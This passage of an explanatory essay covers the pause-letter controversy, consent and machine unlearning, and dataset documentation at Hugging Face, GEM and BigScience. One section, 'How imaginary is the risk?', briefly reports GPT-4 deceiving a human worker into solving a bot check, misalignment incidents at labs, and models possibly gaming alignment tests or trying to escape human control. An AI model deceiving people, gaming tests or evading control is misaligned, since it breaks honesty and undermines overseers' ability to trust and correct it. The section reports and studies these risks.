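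The institute's funding raised a similar suspicion. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefit the institute's supporters. Tegmark replied that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. The funding is a reason to read the letter carefully, but the risks it describes have to be judged separately.

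### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

The authors' claim about distraction is partly testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Participants in two of the experiments were all American, and those in the third were half American and half British.

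Each person in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the comparison. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, also how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

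Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the second study, the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third study, with 4,800 people, the change was +0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. Participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

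This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people stop caring about bias, but much weaker evidence about legislators. A survey respondent can rate two dangers at nine out of ten without giving up anything, whereas a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one bill has a month less for another. The experiments also measured answers soon after people saw a handful of headlines, while McMillan-Major and her co-authors were complaining about a campaign. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating models as human, interprets the result similarly and leaves open whether such narratives affect funding, expertise and regulation.

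Existential risk did win political attention. The philosopher Huw Price, who signed the pause letter, notes in *Big bang, low bar* that the White House and 10 Downing Street were discussing it before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is harder to say whether it drew that attention away from other harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one version of this argument, in which warnings of extinction increase hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about extinction. It accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. A proper test would compare bills, hearings and research grants before and after March 2023, and a survey would not be enough.

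### How imaginary is the risk?

The four wrote that concern should not focus on "imaginary" digital minds. In March 2023 there was little direct evidence against this view. In its FAQs, the institute cited a test in which GPT-4, when prompted, tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and a drug-discovery model that researchers had repurposed to design biochemical weapons. Both examples are worrying, but people set the goal in each.

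In 2026, however, Anthropic concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They gave much less credit to safeguards or training. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

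A defender of the 2023 statement can take some comfort from the word "low", but that judgment rests on limits on capability that developers are working hard to remove. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion assessment based on far more access, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

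Cotra (2026) reports in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. Some industry researchers and leaders now want to slow AI development more generally. Cotra also warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that models may simply have learned to do well on the alignment tests.

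"Imaginary" is therefore the wrong word in 2026, though "poorly measured" would be fair. That description leads to a demand the four had already made, that companies show outsiders what they are building. It is also a better criticism of the current situation than the one they made in 2023, because the public still depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal.

### Rules that both sides want

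The institute's main reply to its critics was that present harms and future risks are "not mutually exclusive challenges". Its FAQs list discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour and environmental damage as harms that AI systems already cause. The April brief turned the letter's general requests into seven recommendations, several of them close to what the four had asked for.

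| Subject | Future of Life Institute | Authors' statement |
|---|---|---|
| Training more powerful models | A halt of at least six months | Neither endorses nor opposes a halt |
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and standards for identifying it | Agrees, and wants it always to be clear |
| Liability | Strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems | Companies answer for what their products generate |
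| Outside scrutiny | Compulsory third-party audits and certification | Compulsory disclosure of training data and architecture |
| Computing power | Risk assessment before access to large amounts | No proposal |
| Workers | Not among the seven recommendations | Protection from exploitative practices |

The differences follow from what each side fears. Controlling access to computing power makes sense if the worst danger is a model that nobody has trained yet. An artist whose pictures are in an existing model gains more from a disclosure rule. But that rule would help both an auditor looking for dangerous capabilities and a linguist looking for a missing dialect, because both need to know what went into the model.

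The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* makes this case from the existential-risk side. The pause letter also cited the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, who stood by the letter's contents. Two of the paper's three examples come from a brief by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The centre argues that legal liability would compensate people for bias and misinformation and also give companies a reason to think about safety early. Closer scrutiny of training data could reduce bias, protect copyright holders and help prevent a system from learning the wrong goal. The third example, human oversight, would let someone overrule a biased decision or switch off a hazardous system.

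*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that present harms can themselves make a catastrophe more likely. An AI system that spreads falsehoods need not be intelligent to make a society worse at dealing with climate change or nuclear weapons. The pause letter also cited this paper, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen objected too. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

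Later in 2023, members of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where "Stochastic Parrots" had appeared, made a similar argument in a milder tone. In their statement, they cited algorithms that deny people life-saving healthcare and language models that worsen manipulation, and urged policymakers to use the tools that researchers have already developed. They did not mention longtermism. Gebru is the only one of the four listed authors on the published list of names, but at least five people who signed the pause letter are also there, including Andrew Critch and Vincent Conitzer, and they evidently saw no contradiction in supporting both.

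### Consent, in her own words

McMillan-Major's own account of her concerns is more specific than the joint statement. Monika Sengul-Jones interviewed her for the University of Washington in 2024. The interview, *What Does Consent Mean in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)?*, appeared as a transcript because McMillan-Major did not want a recording of her voice online. She explains that a voice identifies its owner, and that crawlers could collect hers for training without asking her.

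In the interview, McMillan-Major returns to two of the statement's three harms, the taking of data and the concentration of power. Existential risk does not come up. When Sengul-Jones asks whether relying on models will make people stupider, McMillan-Major says she is less concerned about that than about people giving up their rights to personal data "in exchange for ease". She worries that society will come to see this trade as normal and fail to notice that it concentrates power in a few big companies, though she says it doesn't have to be that way.

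Her alternative starts with a stricter standard of consent, taken from writing on bodily consent, which says that consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific (FRIES). She argues that a system that takes everyone's data unless they object does not have their consent, because many people don't know they can object. She considers clicking "accept" to get past a terms-of-service window no better, and calls it "as-quickly-as-possible consent".

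She contrasts the click with how a researcher might approach a family whose ancestor appears in an archived recording. The researcher asks that family about that recording, explains how the project will use and share it, and says what the community will get in return. The researcher is responsible for making sure the family understands. Her planning toolkit, C3DAR, was meant to prompt this kind of conversation.

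It is hard to see how anyone could get active consent from the people who wrote several billion web pages. One answer is to build smaller datasets, as "Stochastic Parrots" recommended in 2021, but that has a drawback she doesn't discuss. "Stochastic Parrots" criticized web crawls for leaving out people on the margins. Requiring everyone's active consent could leave out more of them unless somebody asks them, and those with the most reason to distrust researchers may well say no. She would presumably accept that result, since refusing means little if researchers can override it. A developer who wants a model to work for everyone would find it harder to accept.

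Reversibility is the condition she thinks technology cannot yet meet. Deleting a recording from an archive is easy enough. Once a developer has trained a model on it, though, its influence is spread across the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights like this:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L(old weights, x)

Here x is a small batch of training data, L measures the model's error on it, ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that error fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If one batch contains the recording, adding back that single step would not undo the recording's effect, because the developer computed every later step from weights it had already shifted. The sure method is to return to a copy of the model saved before it trained on the recording and retrain without it. For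 a large model, that may mean repeating most of an expensive training run.

Machine unlearning is the search for ways to get the same result with less computation. McMillan-Major knew that people were working on it but was "not convinced", and said she didn't know how anyone would do it "from a theoretical perspective". That is a little too pessimistic about the theory. A developer can divide the data among several smaller models from the start, combine their answers, and later retrain only the one trained on the recording, though this usually makes the combined system less accurate. Her doubt is more persuasive for a single large model that already exists. Its developer can train it to stop reproducing a text, but that doesn't prove the text no longer influences the model.

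Even a perfect method would need a record of what the developer had used, because people can't ask for a recording to be removed unless they know it is there. Sengul-Jones pictured a crawler running into a data statement and turning back, like Pac-Man. "I hope so someday!" McMillan-Major replied, and explained that existing data statements are for human readers.

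## How was dataset documentation put into practice at Hugging Face, GEM and BigScience?

In 2021, McMillan-Major helped Hugging Face and GEM write templates for documenting datasets in bulk, also with human readers in mind. Hugging Face, a company she was also affiliated with during her doctorate, runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. GEM (Generation, its Evaluation and Metrics) is a benchmark, a shared set of tasks on which researchers compare systems that generate text. Both needed data cards, which are short structured descriptions accompanying each dataset, and GEM also needed model cards.

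### Templates for people who did not make the data

Data statements are meant to be written by people who know the dataset well, but the person who uploads a dataset to Hugging Face may have had no part in making it. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) started from this problem in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, and drew on the 2018 data statement among other examples.

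The team wrote a first version with eight sections and tried it on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another. Hugging Face staff and SNLI's curators commented on the draft. The team then moved the practical details closer to the top and put everything about how the dataset was made into one section, which opens with the reasons for choosing the texts. They also added a section on personal information and broadened "limitations" to include the dataset's possible effects on society.

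GEM's version started from the Hugging Face card, and the team revised it after testing it on two datasets.

| Part of the card | Hugging Face | Main additions for GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Summary, supported tasks, languages | Why the dataset is in GEM |
| Structure | Example records, fields, division into training and test data | Dataset statistics |
| Creation | Reasons for selection, source of the language, annotators, personal information | Communicative goal, changes made for GEM |
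| Considerations for use | Social impact, biases, other limitations | Impact on underserved communities |
| Other information | Curators, licence, citation, contributors | Pointers for further research on the task |

The "communicative goal" is what a generated text is supposed to achieve, which affects how to judge the text. The heading on underserved communities covers languages with few datasets. If the only available recordings of a language come from university students in an experiment, people may treat a model trained on them as representative of the whole language.

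GEM's model card covers social impact, reproducibility and evaluation. The team thought that asking developers to foresee every effect of a model would be overwhelming, so a developer instead picks one design choice, thinks of one way it could hurt someone and proposes a way to measure the harm. In one of their examples, a summarising system trained on Wikipedia might carry Wikipedia's gender bias over into its summaries.

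McMillan-Major and colleagues expected uploaders to lack information and newcomers to lack practice, so they wrote a guide to go with the template. They also filled each empty section with the words "More Information Needed" and put the cards on GitHub, where anyone could edit them. This is a sensible way to document data made by strangers, but it means that a card can exist with almost no information in it. They describe their own design and don't measure how many people completed the cards. They do warn that cards go out of date and that some developers may describe a harm instead of fixing it.

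### A catalogue before a dataset

BigScience let McMillan-Major try documentation on a much larger scale, and before anyone had collected the data. The year-long open collaboration began in May 2021, led at first by Hugging Face and language researchers in France, with a grant of time on a public supercomputer. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people registered. The collaboration trained BLOOM, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters, on 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

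BLOOM was about the size of GPT-3, so McMillan-Major and Mitchell, both listed as authors on "Stochastic Parrots", were now helping to build the kind of model they had criticised. But the paper had also recommended choosing data deliberately and documenting it from the start, and BigScience was a serious attempt to do both.

McMillan-Major was first author, with Alyafeai and colleagues, of *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (2022), the paper on BigScience's catalogue of possible data sources. It describes 13 target language groups: Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, English, French, Indic languages, Indonesian, Niger-Congo languages, Portuguese, Spanish, Vietnamese and programming languages. BigScience chose them partly based on which languages its members knew.

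The team listed almost 40 pieces of information that other BigScience groups wanted about each source and turned the list into an online form. They tested it on real examples, including the newspaper *Le Monde*. Contributors entered the source's languages, where users of those languages lived, the licence and the custodian, meaning whoever owned or managed the source. They could also enter an organisation that held language data, so that someone could approach it later. In the form, the team instructed contributors to assume that a source contained personal information unless they had a very good reason to think otherwise.

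Volunteers filled in the form at online hackathons between October and December 2021. Partners included Masakhane, which works on African languages, and LatinX in AI. In all, 41 people contributed, and by 14 December the catalogue had 192 entries.

| What the catalogue recorded | Entries, out of 192 |
|---|---|
| Language group (an entry can have several) | English 60; Spanish 36; Niger-Congo 29; Vietnamese 29; Chinese 20 |
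| Where the language users live (first place listed) | Asia 61; Europe 46; worldwide 21; Africa 18; Latin America and the Caribbean 17 |
| Licence (an entry can have several) | None recorded 71; open 56; copyright 30; public domain 18; non-commercial 18 |
| Custodian | Universities and research institutions 45; companies 41; communities 2 |

The entries carried 432 language tags, but 380 appeared only once or twice. Chinese appeared in fewer entries than French or Vietnamese, which have far fewer speakers. McMillan-Major and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to who participated. Only 11 people answered their follow-up survey, and most of them had heard about the hackathons through BigScience or its partners.

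Contributors had trouble finding out who managed a source, how large it was and why someone had compiled it. The form also captured little about dialect and nothing explicit about quality. The team suggested splitting the work into smaller tasks, adding reviewers and working with libraries and archives that already describe collections professionally.

More than a third of entries had no licence information, and 84 contained personal information beyond an author's name. Recording this is still useful, because someone assembling a dataset could see these problems before downloading anything. It is more worrying that the catalogue lists only two community custodians. Much of McMillan-Major's dissertation concerns communities' control over their own language data, and communities had that control over almost none of these sources.

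### Who may use the data

A catalogue can record who controls a source, but it doesn't give that person control over what happens to it next. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) proposed an international structure for providing that control. Its 21 authors include Mitchell but not McMillan-Major, whose catalogue and templates it cites.

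Suppose a radio station offers its archive for training. The station is the data provider, and the presenters and callers may be rights-holders in the recordings. The station signs an agreement with a data host, perhaps a national library, which stores the recordings and decides who gets access. A laboratory that wants to train a model is a data modeler and signs another agreement with the library. Each party must pass on the restrictions it received and may add its own. If the station allows only research, the laboratory can't use the archive in a product.

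A caller who finds private information in the archive can ask the library to remove it. Removal only works if nobody else keeps an old copy, so modelers may not redistribute the data, and the host can require them to download a fresh version periodically. Jernite's group wanted hosts around the world, partly because a host near the caller is more likely to work under the same laws and understand the complaint.

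A central Data Stewardship Organization would bring these parties together with lawyers and advocates for affected groups. It would supply standard contracts to providers who can't afford to write their own, and let others use their own licences, such as one based on Māori data sovereignty.

Jernite and colleagues include a draft contract between a provider and a host, but it is weaker than the rest of their proposal. It describes the licence as "irrevocable" and "perpetual" but lets either side end it after giving reasons and 60 days' notice. Both sides must then stop using the data and delete it, but this does not affect any completed "derived work", which the draft defines as any artifact created using the data. A trained model would seem to qualify, so the contract would not oblige anyone to remove a recording's influence from a model, even if engineers found a way to do it.

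BigScience didn't manage to set up the full organisation before training began. It asked some providers, including *Le Monde*, for explicit permission, and kept sources separate until late in the processing so that it could treat each one differently. It judged that it could distribute 223 of the 498 datasets in BLOOM's training data, given their licences, privacy risks and agreements with custodians.

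### What reached BLOOM

The finished training data, called ROOTS, came to 1.6 terabytes. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) report in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* that 62 percent of it came from sources that participants had selected and documented. These included the catalogue, which had grown to 252 sources by then, but also a separate list of Arabic resources, websites that participants suggested and a large collection of computer code. Code alone makes up about 11 percent of ROOTS, so the catalogue can have supplied at most about half of the data.

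The other 38 percent came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of crawled web pages. BigScience used it partly because it wanted BLOOM to be comparable with earlier models, which relied on such crawls. Without OSCAR, the project was also about a third short of the text it needed to make the best use of its computing time. The computing budget therefore set the size of the dataset, although "Stochastic Parrots" had recommended that the documentation budget should set it.

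McMillan-Major is credited with gathering lists of closed-class words in many languages for ROOTS. These words, such as "the", "of" and "and", belong to small groups that rarely gain new members. They are common in ordinary prose but rare on pages stuffed with search terms to attract clicks. The software calculated their share of the words on each page and discarded pages below a threshold chosen by native speakers. The team found this to be one of the best ways to detect text that no human had written.

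Native speakers also made the lists of words for filtering out pornographic spam. They were told to leave out insults, medical terms and any word for race or sexual orientation. This was a clear improvement on the list that had removed many pages by or about gay people from Google's corpus. The filter caught about 1 percent of documents in each language.

The selection of languages improved less. Niger-Congo languages appeared in 15 percent of the original catalogue entries, but they make up about 0.03 percent of the text in ROOTS, and more than half of that is Swahili. English makes up 30 percent. Many of the African entries were organisations, not texts, and some languages have little text online. BigScience then widened the gap by using the crawl for 13 languages, none of them Niger-Congo.

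Laurençon and colleagues call it "next to impossible" to identify the individual contributors to a web crawl and ask for their consent. The same difficulty applies to some catalogued datasets, since a large part of the Chinese text came from WuDao, which was itself built from the web. A dataset can therefore have a catalogue entry and a custodian even if nobody asked the people who wrote its text for consent.

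### Has documentation become normal?

On Hugging Face, the most downloaded datasets usually have complete documentation. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou (2024) examined 7,433 data cards there in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 percent of datasets with no downloads. This comparison can't show whether good cards attract users or popular datasets attract people willing to write cards.

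What people write in a section matters more than whether they fill it in. In the cards for the most downloaded datasets, description and structure took up about 70 percent of the text, while considerations for use took up 2.1 percent. People wrote much less about whom the data might hurt than about what helps someone load it, although documenting possible harm was one of the main reasons for having the cards.

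The largest developers are less open. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the drop partly reflects a change in what they measured. Training data was still among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

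Legislators have begun to require some disclosure. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models already on the market at that point have until August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce the requirement from August 2026. The official template for the summary includes the names of large public datasets and the most heavily crawled web domains. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets, including whether these contain copyrighted or personal material, but it sets no penalty of its own.

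These laws partly meet the 2023 statement's demand for openness. They also partly address an objection that McMillan-Major discusses in her dissertation. Gansky and McDonald argued in 2022 that nothing forces anyone to document a dataset, or to repair a harm that the documentation reveals. McMillan-Major agreed, and added that institutions outside universities have little incentive to be transparent. Documentation suits academics, she noted, because it produces something they can publish and others can cite.

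She had evidence that documentation is still worth doing. A survey of machine learning projects in India, Africa and the United States found that poor documentation contributed to later problems in 20 percent of 53 cases. Teams lost time on the wrong data, or had to abandon data they could no longer use. These losses give developers a good reason to document their data, but they have little to do with fairness to the people in the data.

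She also warned that researchers can discuss best practices with a community to win its consent and then not follow them. She wanted some way to hold such researchers to account, but she didn't think governments were the obvious choice, because they have violated the rights of minoritised communities as readily as companies and universities have. For Indigenous communities, she preferred to strengthen tribal governance. She acknowledged that the legal route is more complicated for deaf communities, whose language rights are tied to disability law.

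The new disclosure rules don't solve most of that problem. A community might learn from a summary that a developer had crawled an archive's website. It probably wouldn't learn whether its own recordings were in the training data, and it wouldn't gain the right to remove them.
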